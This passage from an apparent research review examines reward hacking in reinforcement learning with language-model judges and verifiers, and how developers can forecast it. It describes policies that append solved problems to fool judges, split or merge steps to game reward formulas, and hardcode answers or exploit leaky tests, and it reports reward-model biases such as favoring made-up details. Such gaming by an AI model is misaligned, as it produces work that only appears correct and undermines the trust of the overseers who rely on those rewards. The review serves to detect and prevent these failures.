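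ProcessBench contains models' attempts at the stated problems, which would not normally include this trick. An auditor who thought of it could append a solved problem to each of a few hundred wrong solutions and count how many each judge accepts. The same test would help explain why the policy took longer to exploit the verdict-only judge. If that judge accepted fewer of the altered solutions, the delay would reflect its lower false-positive rate. If it accepted just as many, the policy may just have happened to find the trick later.

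A few format rules stopped the exploit. A response received no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. These rules work whatever problem the policy appends. A careful developer could have written them before training, although the benchmark scores didn't show that they were needed.

With the rules in place, the policy trained with the judge that wrote out its reasons averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. A policy rewarded for matching the true answers averaged 43.9%. The judge without written reasons scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the policy trained with it averaged only 44.1% on the mathematics benchmarks.

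### One judge under several reward formulas

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewards that used the judge's verdicts on individual steps. The judge stayed the same, but the policy exploited it differently depending on how the reward formula combined those verdicts.

| How the reward used the step verdicts | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | To split simple operations into many steps |
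| Final verdict reinforced only the steps whose own verdicts agreed with it | To write ever more steps |
| Each step's score divided by the number of steps | To put the whole solution into one step |

The first formula was 0.6y + 0.4k/n, where y is the final verdict (1 or 0) and k of the n steps are correct. A failed solution with one wrong step earns 0.379 if it has 19 steps and 0.390 if it has 39, because the extra correct steps dilute the error. The gain is tiny, but GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so it can still matter when every solution in the group has the same final verdict. On one problem, the policy's solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270.

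The third formula had the opposite effect. Each step of a flawless ten-step solution earns 0.1, while the only step of a flawless one-step solution earns 1, far above the group's average step score.

A developer could have predicted that one formula would favor more steps and another fewer by auditing the complete reward, but not by auditing the judge's verdicts alone. The developer would only need to split or merge the steps in some stored solutions, without changing the mathematics, and recompute the reward.

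Even that would fail for another reward the team tested, which used no judge and treated the most common answer among the policy's 16 solutions as correct. A stored response has no fixed score under this rule, because its reward depends on the policy's other 15 solutions. Accuracy at first kept pace with that of a policy trained on true answers, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

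### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric can also be incomplete, so that a policy earns a high score for a poor answer even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from judge errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as satisfied. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

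A panel of three stronger models that had no part in training graded the same responses as the training judge, with the same rubrics, to find the judge's errors. To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers compared the panel's preferences between trained and untrained policies when it used the rubric and when it did not.

Every 25 training iterations, they measured the judge's error rate as the share, by weight, of the criteria it had newly marked as satisfied that all three panel members rejected. The table shows this rate alongside a static audit of the untrained policy's responses and the change in overall quality, as rated on a seven-point scale by evaluators without a rubric.

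| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

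The static audit correctly predicted which judge the policy would exploit more, but gave little indication of how much. This was partly because the audit counted errors among all criteria, while the later measure counted them only among new credits. With GPT-4o-mini, two-thirds to three-quarters of the new credits were wrong by the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 of these errors. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These shares were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. They also hardly changed during training, which mostly produced more errors of the same kinds. A close reading of errors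 on the untrained policy's responses might therefore have revealed all three kinds, at least when described this broadly.

Better judging did not remove the gaps in the rubrics. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

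The rubric's weighting is a likely reason for the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose by 14.9 percentage points in the first group and fell by 2.0 in the second. After weighting, the first change added about 13 points of reward and the second removed about 0.2. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

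The last column of the quality table roughly shows how much each problem contributed. Switching to the more accurate judge removed about 58% of the decline in medicine and 81% in science. Gaps in the rubric could account for most of the rest, although GPT-OSS-120B still made some errors. These estimates come from one training run per setting. The evaluators were also language models, and part of the decline may reflect their bias against long answers.

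An audit of the judge can't find these gaps, because it checks only whether the judge applied each criterion correctly. If no criterion covers false sentences, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly won't penalize them. A developer could instead test the rubric by adding false or irrelevant sentences to good answers and checking whether the score falls. This test covers only the faults the developer thinks to add.

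### Searching for flaws before training

An automated search can try far more candidates than an auditor would write by hand. The simplest kind starts from a known exploit. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three English openers from the collapsed run. They tested six of the closest matches on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the grade-school problems and "mental process" on 16%. The search found new strings that worked, but it needed those openers to begin with.

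In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases without starting from a known exploit. They gave a language model sampled responses with their reward scores and asked it to suggest features that might raise the score. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored responses higher on average with the feature, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgment, preferred them without it. The researchers kept the features with the best trade-offs between these two measures, asked a language model for variations, and repeated the process.

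The researchers searched for biases in a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They searched by topic because a bias may exist for only some requests. The model favored lists in how-to guides, for example, but not across a broad mix of prompts. Searches on 20 topics produced 17 candidate biases, all from seven of the topics. Ten of the 17 were still significant on new prompts under a strict test.

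Their most surprising result was that the reward model often preferred responses with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature by chance, after one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often Claude preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
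| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search found a more worrying bias on questions about invented events: the reward model favored answers that quoted a named official without a source. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they tested answers with any kind of made-up detail. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, though Claude preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time.

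*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied a similar idea to verifiers that are ordinary programs, such as answer checkers and code tests. Its method adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see where it fails. The method generates adversarial responses and runs each one through both a flawed verifier and a stricter one. A response that only the flawed verifier accepts is a likely exploit. The comparison misses any bug that both verifiers share.

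### Why search and training find different flaws

These searches don't show a language model learning an exploit that a search had already found. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for biases without first optimizing a language model, and they measured the biases on rewritten pairs. They speculate that the bias toward made-up details helps explain why models become more convincing during preference training, but testing this would require a training run.

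*Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports that search, repeated queries to the verifier, and a tabular form of reinforcement learning all exploited verifier bugs to get high rewards for incorrect responses. A tabular learner keeps a separate entry for each possible choice, so it can try every option on a short list, but a language model chooses among far more responses and may never sample one that the verifier wrongly accepts.

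A search can find different flaws in the judge from those that training reinforces, because the two draw on different responses. Both outcomes depend on a flaw's false-positive rate, but exposure in training also depends on how often the policy already writes responses with that flaw, while discovery by search depends on how often the search proposes them. These two frequencies can differ by many orders of magnitude.

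The search found a reward for triple spaces, but a policy in training would probably never learn to write them unless it sometimes did so already. The search began with responses that models had really produced, and each round of variations could move further from them. It also went through versions with typos and repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. A policy in training would have learned to avoid those features, so it could not have reached triple spaces the same way. Language models do often make up details, and the reward for that was about six times as large as for triple spaces, so that bias seems more urgent to fix.

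Training can also produce behaviors that a search would be unlikely to propose, because a policy can change gradually, with each small change earning slightly more reward. The growth from 19 steps to 39 is an example. No single response along the way looks like an exploit, and a language model asked for suspicious features might not list the number of steps.

Searching for flaws that the judge accepts is useful even when the current policy doesn't produce them, since another policy trained against the same judge might. But a developer can't tell from a long list of these flaws which to fix first. A short optimization against the judge would find only flaws that the policy itself produces. Estimating how likely the starting policy is to produce each flaw on the list would take less compute.

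## Early signals: estimating an exploit's likelihood before it is common

In Prime Intellect's planted-word runs, words with higher starting rates spread sooner, but some exploits are too rare for a developer to estimate their starting rates by counting. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a developer can't tell from a count of zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

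When an exploit is a fixed string, such as a lone brace, the developer can compute its probability directly from the model, as Lyu and colleagues did. Most exploits have no fixed wording, because many different programs can cheat the same test. In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the rates of such exploits by importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events.

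### Reweighting what a biased source produces

Importance sampling estimates how likely a rare event is by sampling from a source in which the event is common, then correcting for that source's bias. EleutherAI applied it to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers had the model continue from a prefix, the first few words of reasoning that leads toward an exploit. They recorded whether the finished answer was an exploit, and weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that prefix unaided.

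Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes prefix y, q(y) the probability that the source writes it, and r(y) the share of completions from y that are exploits. The model's exploit rate is

Σ p(y) · r(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · r(y).

The right-hand side is an average over prefixes from the source, so m samples give the estimate

(1/m) · Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if completion i is an exploit and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is correct on average if the source can write every prefix that the model can.

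Suppose a model begins its reasoning with a plan to cheat once in 10,000 responses, and 20% of those responses end in an exploit. The exploit rate is 0.002%, so a developer would need to sample 50,000 responses from the model to see one exploit on average. If the developer instead takes prefixes from a source that writes the plan half the time, about 50 of 100 prefixes contain the plan and about 10 lead to exploits. Each exploit is weighted by the plan's probability under the model divided by its probability under the source, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated exploit rate is then 10 × 0.0002/100, which is the correct 0.002%.

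Suppose the model also exploits the verifier by accident in 0.1% of the responses that begin normally. The true rate is then about 0.102%. The other 50 prefixes from the source are normal, and there is a 95% chance that none leads to an exploit, which leaves the estimate near 0.002%, about 50 times too low. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single accidental exploit has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 2%. The average over many repetitions is right, but any one estimate will probably be far too low.

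### Prefixes from a fine-tuned copy

A useful prefix must lead to exploits and be something the model might write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which applies the method to harmful outputs, notes that the ideal source would produce each output in proportion to its probability under the model times its harmfulness. Nobody can sample from that source directly, so the paper samples from a copy of the model with its activations steered toward harm.

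EleutherAI instead fine-tuned a copy, which it calls the donor, on coding problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. It then had the donor reason before answering. About 34% of the answers were still exploits, and the reasoning usually included an explicit intention to cheat. Because the fine-tuning data included no reasoning text, the donor's reasoning should still resemble the original model's.

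The study examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. Each problem came with a secure verifier and a flawed one that might, for example, reveal the expected answers or let the submitted program influence its own test. A submission counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed verifier but failed the secure one. The prompts contained hints about the flaws.

| Source of the prefix | Log-probability of 5 words | Exploits after 5 words | Log-probability of 100 words | Exploits after 100 words |
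|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to write exploit reasoning | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

At five words, the donor and Claude prefixes differ by 13 in natural-log probability, so GPT-OSS-20B was about 440,000 times as likely to write a typical donor prefix as a typical Claude one. Longer donor prefixes led to more exploits, but GPT-OSS-20B was much less likely to write them.

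### Estimates compared with counts

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and compared the estimates with counted exploit rates throughout training. Four of the exploit types did not appear in the counts until step 25.

| Step | Estimate, all types | Counted rate, all types | Estimate, four late types | Counted rate, four late types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
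| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.0075 | 0.040 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

EleutherAI describes the estimates up to step 15 as two to five orders of magnitude too low. At step 1, only two of about 10,000 attempts were exploits, which is too few to give a precise rate but enough to show that the estimate was thousands of times too low. In a run of 76,800 responses, as in the math-judge experiments, a developer relying on the estimate would expect about 0.0002 exploits, while the counted rate gives about 22.

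Later estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. A few heavily weighted samples can cause this, and the researchers generated only one to three completions for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefix length.

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the counted exploits for words such as "exploit" and "bypass". These words were absent from the reasoning for 62.5% of the 56 exploits at step 15 and 16.7% of the 192 at step 44. Where they did appear at step 44, the first typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. Most early exploits therefore came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a program the flawed verifier accepted, like the accidental exploits in the constructed example. The donor's prefixes state an intention to cheat from the start, so they miss these cases.

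*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports a similar failure of importance sampling, which often finds no example of the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. For a developer deciding whether to leave a flaw unfixed, underestimates do more harm. In the paper's tests, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were heavily penalized.

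The missed exploits may matter less for predicting what training will amplify. In one coding environment that Deng and colleagues studied, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first, and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated. Accidental passes also did not spread in Zhang's study of leaky programming tests. The rate of deliberate exploits might therefore be more useful for prediction, but EleutherAI did not compare its estimates with a count of deliberate exploits alone.

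### Predicting from the trend

Even a badly biased estimate of an exploit's likelihood can be useful if it rises before the model starts using the exploit more often. EleutherAI fitted a line to the early estimates for each exploit type and used the line's slope to predict whether the model would later use that type in more than 10% of its responses.

| Method | AUC using checkpoints up to about step 5 | AUC using checkpoints up to about step 14 |
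|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, donor prefixes | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, prefixes from fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, prefixes from Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

An AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 1.00 means that every type that emerged had a steeper slope than every type that didn't. The test had only 16 cases. Eight were exploit types in the model trained on exploits, of which six passed 10% and two stayed below it. The other eight came from control training on unrelated data, which never led to frequent exploitation.

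Knowing only which model had trained on exploits would give a forecaster an AUC of 0.90, because it separates the six positive cases from eight of the ten negatives. The perfect result therefore depends on the other two negatives having flatter slopes than the six positives, which would happen by chance one time in 28. EleutherAI acknowledges that the controls made the task too easy and that two such cases are too few for a confident conclusion.

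The test may have been even easier. According to the post, the exploits used for training differed from those used for testing, but the post also lists the 611 test problems as the training data, and its epoch counts match that number. The results also don't include an AUC for simply counting exploits, although the counted rate rose tenfold between steps 1 and 6.

The researchers chose supervised fine-tuning because it was cheaper and gave more predictable learning curves than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* had earlier found that Qwen 3 models learned to exploit very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning can make an exploit more likely even if the model never produces it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a low starting estimate means that a model will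 exploit late or not at all under reinforcement learning.

### A capability that appears before exploitation

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an early signal in runs that did use reinforcement learning. The signal, which they call PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect), is a model's ability to tell whether a solution is correct, predict whether a flawed verifier will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass.

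The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes, and a complete set of tests measured the true goal. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the incomplete program but less than 10% of those in the complete set.

The team measured the three abilities by reading the model's reasoning during training, asking it direct questions about a fixed set of solutions, and examining its activations. Two other language models graded the reasoning and the answers from 0 to 5. The main PRIME score is the share of exploits in the fixed set for which the model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4.

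In the direct questions, the model passed the study's threshold for judging correctness around step 27, for predicting acceptance around step 47, and for explaining the exploit around step 103. Exploitation reached 25% of responses and stayed there from about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 around step 124, 40 steps earlier. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so this lead does not test a rule fixed in advance.

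The table groups 200 checkpoints from before onset by score and current exploitation rate, and shows the exploitation rate 20 steps later. This tests whether the score helps predict later exploitation beyond what the current rate already predicts.

| Current exploitation rate | Low PRIME score | Middle PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
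| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely exploited the tests but had a high score was therefore at greater risk than one that exploited them more often but had a low score. This is the paper's best evidence that the score can forecast exploitation. But the score and the exploitation rate both rise during training, and the comparison doesn't hold the training step fixed, so some of the score's predictive power may come from high-scoring checkpoints being later ones.

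The score is a less reliable guide to severity across models. At the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family had a score of 0.10 and an exploitation rate of 8%, compared with 0.78 and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had a higher score than either (0.82) and an exploitation rate of only 48%.

The model's reasoning changed in a way that fits EleutherAI's observation about accidental and deliberate exploits. When it discussed fixed exploits at step 40, it defended them as correct 82% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. But about a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked directly were missing from what it wrote during training, so reading the reasoning was not enough.

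The activation measure rose 4 to 7 steps before the corresponding answers. But the researchers computed the activation directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation was established, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer could use them as an early warning only by taking them from a previous run. Removing the directions from the model's activations lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points, which suggests that they contribute to the behavior.

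*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a smaller GRPO experiment in which activation probes detected exploits almost perfectly, but simple checks of the output, such as string matching, did just as well. The model learned only obvious exploits, and probing activations may add little for detecting those.

### Reading a signal during training and forecasting before it

The PRIME score measures a model's ability to exploit, which the model can have without using. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests at step 180, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the score hardly changed. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

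A developer also can't use the score to choose between judges before training, because it depends only on the policy and would be the same for every judge. It becomes informative once training against a particular judge has begun to change the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another such signal, computed from the policy's log-probabilities, which detects when a policy trained against a weak rubric judge stops improving. Developers can use these signals to decide when to stop a run, but only after paying for part of it.

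SimHack, a simulator built by Deng and colleagues, forecasts when cheating will dominate before training starts. It represents each training prompt by the probabilities of a correct, cheating or other response. At each simulated step, it samples responses, computes their rewards relative to the group, and updates the probabilities, including those for other prompts. The researchers fitted the update rule to ten full runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when cheating would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups.

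The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setup to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had zero error on one setup, probably because cheating never became dominant in it. Without that setup, the average errors are about 13% and 27%.

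The ten small runs used about as much compute as three runs of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute only when a developer wants to compare many setups. Unlike a short trial run against a new judge, it also requires earlier runs in which models found the exploit on the same prompts. It needs a starting rate for every prompt as well. The researchers estimated these rates from 1,024 responses per prompt, a sample that would usually miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses. SimHack replaces a count of zero with a small positive number, so its forecast for a very rare exploit depends partly on the number chosen.

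## Short optimization runs as a forecast

A developer can also forecast exploitation by briefly optimizing against the judge, noting which behaviors become more common, and extrapolating. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of test, called a probe run, for corrected judges. Because a probe run uses responses the policy actually produces, it can reveal flaws that nobody has listed. But it must be long enough for those flaws to show and similar enough to the full run to predict it.

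### Three kinds of probe and what they cost

Best-of-N sampling from the starting policy needs no training, so it is the probe that takes the least compute. A short reinforcement learning run takes more compute but lets the policy change. The developer can also train a smaller policy against the same judge, for all or part of the planned steps.

| Probe | Approximate cost | Basis for the figure |
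|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 on 100 prompts | 6,400 responses to sample and judge | As many as in 25 steps of the math-judge runs |
| 100 steps, 1-billion-parameter policy, reward from a program | $0.64 and 30 minutes | Prime Intellect |
| 100 steps, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, language model judge | 1.6 GPU hours | A third of an average 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues |
| 100 steps, 0.6-billion-parameter policy, coding tests | 5.6 GPU hours | Average over 195 runs by Deng and colleagues |
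| 100 steps, 4-billion-parameter policy, coding tests | 25 GPU hours | Average over 110 runs by Deng and colleagues |

The studies used different hardware, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The smaller of those two policies has about a seventh as many parameters as the larger but uses more than a fifth as much compute per step.

### What best-of-N can show

For a best-of-N probe, the developer samples 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, has the judge score them, and compares the winners with the rest. One set of samples also gives the result for every smaller N. If M responses are sorted from lowest to highest score, the one in position i wins a random draw of N of them with probability

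C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the responses this way shows how a feature's share changes as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for their best-of-N curves.

For best-of-N sampling with N = 64, the KL divergence is log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats. This is mild optimization, but it can be enough to reveal a poor judge. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise and performance declined once N passed 16, or about 1.8 nats. Best-of-N also resembles the optimum of the penalized training objective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution comes close to that optimum.

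A behavior with starting rate p appears at least once among N responses with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.16%, the rate of "Tuesday" in the planted-word runs, this is about 10% at N = 64, so only about that share of winners would show the behavior even if the judge always ranked it first. That would still be easy to detect, because over 500 prompts about 49 winners would show the behavior, compared with about one under random selection.

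A verifier that only accepts or rejects produces many ties, which the KL formula assumes away. If the developer picks at random among the accepted responses to a prompt, a behavior's share of the winners can't exceed its share of those responses, which is

propensity × false-positive rate / q₀,

where q₀ is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. In the math-judge run with the claim of authority, this comes to about 0.0213 × 0.61/0.2, or 6.5%, however large N is. But the formula is also proportional to exposure. Among prompts with similar acceptance rates, ranking worthless behaviors by their share of the winners should therefore give the same order as ranking them by exposure, and the developer doesn't need a list of strings beforehand.

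### What best-of-N can't show

Best-of-N selects once from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning samples again after every update, so the effect of selection compounds. "Tuesday" reached 47.7% of responses after 100 training steps, far above the 10% ceiling for best-of-64. If the developer trained the policy to imitate the best-of-64 winners perfectly and then ran best-of-64 again, "Tuesday" would appear in 99.9% of the new winners, provided the judge ranked responses containing the word first in both rounds. Two such rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096.

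Features that vary by degree have a similar limit. If response length is normally distributed and the judge rewards nothing else, best-of-64 raises the average length by about 2.3 standard deviations. Training can go further because each update shifts the whole distribution, as happened when the number of steps in the math solutions gradually doubled.

Best-of-N also misses behaviors that depend on earlier updates. In the math-judge runs, some patterns spread only after another exploit had raised the average reward. The starting policy already produced these patterns, but a single round of selection would not show that they would later overtake the first exploit.

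### Extrapolating from Gao and colleagues' curves

Extrapolating from mild to strong optimization goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as the true goal. Their policies mostly had 1.2 billion parameters, and the reward models they optimized against had from 3 million to 3 billion. True reward followed d(a − bd) under best-of-N and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and each method has its own a and b.

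"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is good evidence for this kind of extrapolation. However, the test extended d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because it was chosen after the later data had been seen.

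Extrapolation is also harder under reinforcement learning. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak in true reward at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

for reinforcement learning. If a/b is 3, the second peak is at about 55 nats. If a developer overestimates a/b by 10%, the predicted peak moves to about 99 nats. The same error in the best-of-N formula changes the KL divergence at the peak by only 21%.

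A short run gives little information about where the peak is. In these experiments, KL divergence without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. According to the formula, a run that stops a tenth of the way to the peak has achieved a third of the maximum gain, and true reward is still rising. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold in that region, which is the one a very short run measures.

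Later work supports the shape of the curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that implies the gain in true reward for a judge trained on 100,000 comparisons should level off at roughly 11.5 nats of optimization, far more than best-of-64 applies.

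These curves also don't show which bias the policy will exploit, because they describe total reward averaged over many prompts. Results for single prompts can be erratic. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best-of-10 answer was a sponge. Its best-of-100 answer described a tornado, which the small reward model scored higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and the large one scored much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the judge deliberately.

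### How long a probe has to run

A short optimization run can miss exploitation that starts later. Wang and colleagues planted biases of equal size in a rubric judge and found exploitation in six settings, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A 100-step run would have reached two of these onsets, and a run of 200 or 300 steps would have reached three. The count depends somewhat on how onset is defined, since the onset at step 301 moves as late as step 443 under other thresholds the researchers tried.

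A policy doesn't always exploit a weak judge early, either. To check their method, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against a judge they had built to accept any answer that wasn't in the usual box. The policy began to exploit it only at step 150, after earning about 300 rewards for such answers.

A developer can use the timing law from the math-judge runs to choose the probe's length. Onset came at about step 281/x, where x is the exposure, so a 100-step probe should reach the onset of patterns with an exposure above about 2.8. Individual forecasts had wide windows, though, so a pattern would need an exposure above about 5 for the developer to be fairly sure of seeing its onset within 100 steps. Suppose the developer worries about an unlisted flaw that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts half the time. With 256 responses per step, the flaw's exposure is 1.28, and the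 probe would need about 220 steps.

The constant 281 applies only to that setup, but the inverse relationship implies more generally that a probe a tenth as long as the full run, with the same settings, will reach onset only for flaws with at least ten times the minimum exposure the full run needs.

A trend might appear before onset. In the simplified model of GRPO described earlier, a rare pattern's share p grows at a rate proportional to p². Solving that equation gives

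1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − ηgt,

where p₀ is the starting share, η the learning rate and g the pattern's average advantage. The developer could therefore plot 1/p against the training step and extend the line to zero to estimate when the pattern will take over. Halfway to that point, the share has only doubled. At 90% of the way, it has grown tenfold.

The estimate is unreliable when the share is small. If a pattern rises from 1% to 1.25% over the first 100 steps, the line reaches zero at step 500. But with 5,000 responses sampled at each point, the standard error of the rise is about 0.21 percentage points, so the pattern might not be spreading at all.

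Another possible early signal is how strongly a feature went with good answers in the first 60 steps, which Wang and colleagues found was linked to when exploitation began. Ranking the six settings by this measure gives a correlation of 0.83 with the actual order of onset. But the policy exploited the bias in all six, so this is no evidence about whether exploitation will start.

A developer should also set up the probe by configuring the full run and stopping it early, so that both follow the same learning-rate schedule. Many trainers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that ends near zero. If a 100-step run has its own complete curve, its learning rates add up to about half the total for 100 steps at the full rate. For the first 100 steps of a 400-step curve, they add up to about 95% of that total.

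### A comparison of probe lengths in small games

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of a probe directly, though in a very different setting. A language model wrote reward functions for agents in MiniGrid, small grid-world games in which an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The probe was a short training run, after which the researchers gave the language model the results and asked it to revise the function. They then trained the agent for 3,000 episodes.

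| Game | Success after 300-episode probes | After 500-episode probes | After 800-episode probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that longer probes give more reliable observations, especially in hard games. The evidence is thin because each figure is an average over only three random seeds. With 500-episode probes, KeyCorridor agents succeeded 40% of the time in this comparison, but 86.7% of the time in the study's main experiment, which used ten seeds. Much of the apparent effect of probe length could therefore be chance. The table also shows how well the agents did after the revisions, not how accurately the probes forecast exploitation. The researchers say their results don't extend to RLHF.

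A short probe can fail by ending before a diagnostic rule has enough data to trigger. In the study, one rule for detecting a plateau in learning needed more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never trigger in a standard 500-episode probe.

### From a small policy to a large one

Testing a judge with a smaller policy assumes that the larger policy will respond to the judge in similar ways. Gao and colleagues found some support for this. Their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and true reward was nearly the same for both. But they compared only two sizes, and the policies could have exploited different features despite these similar results.

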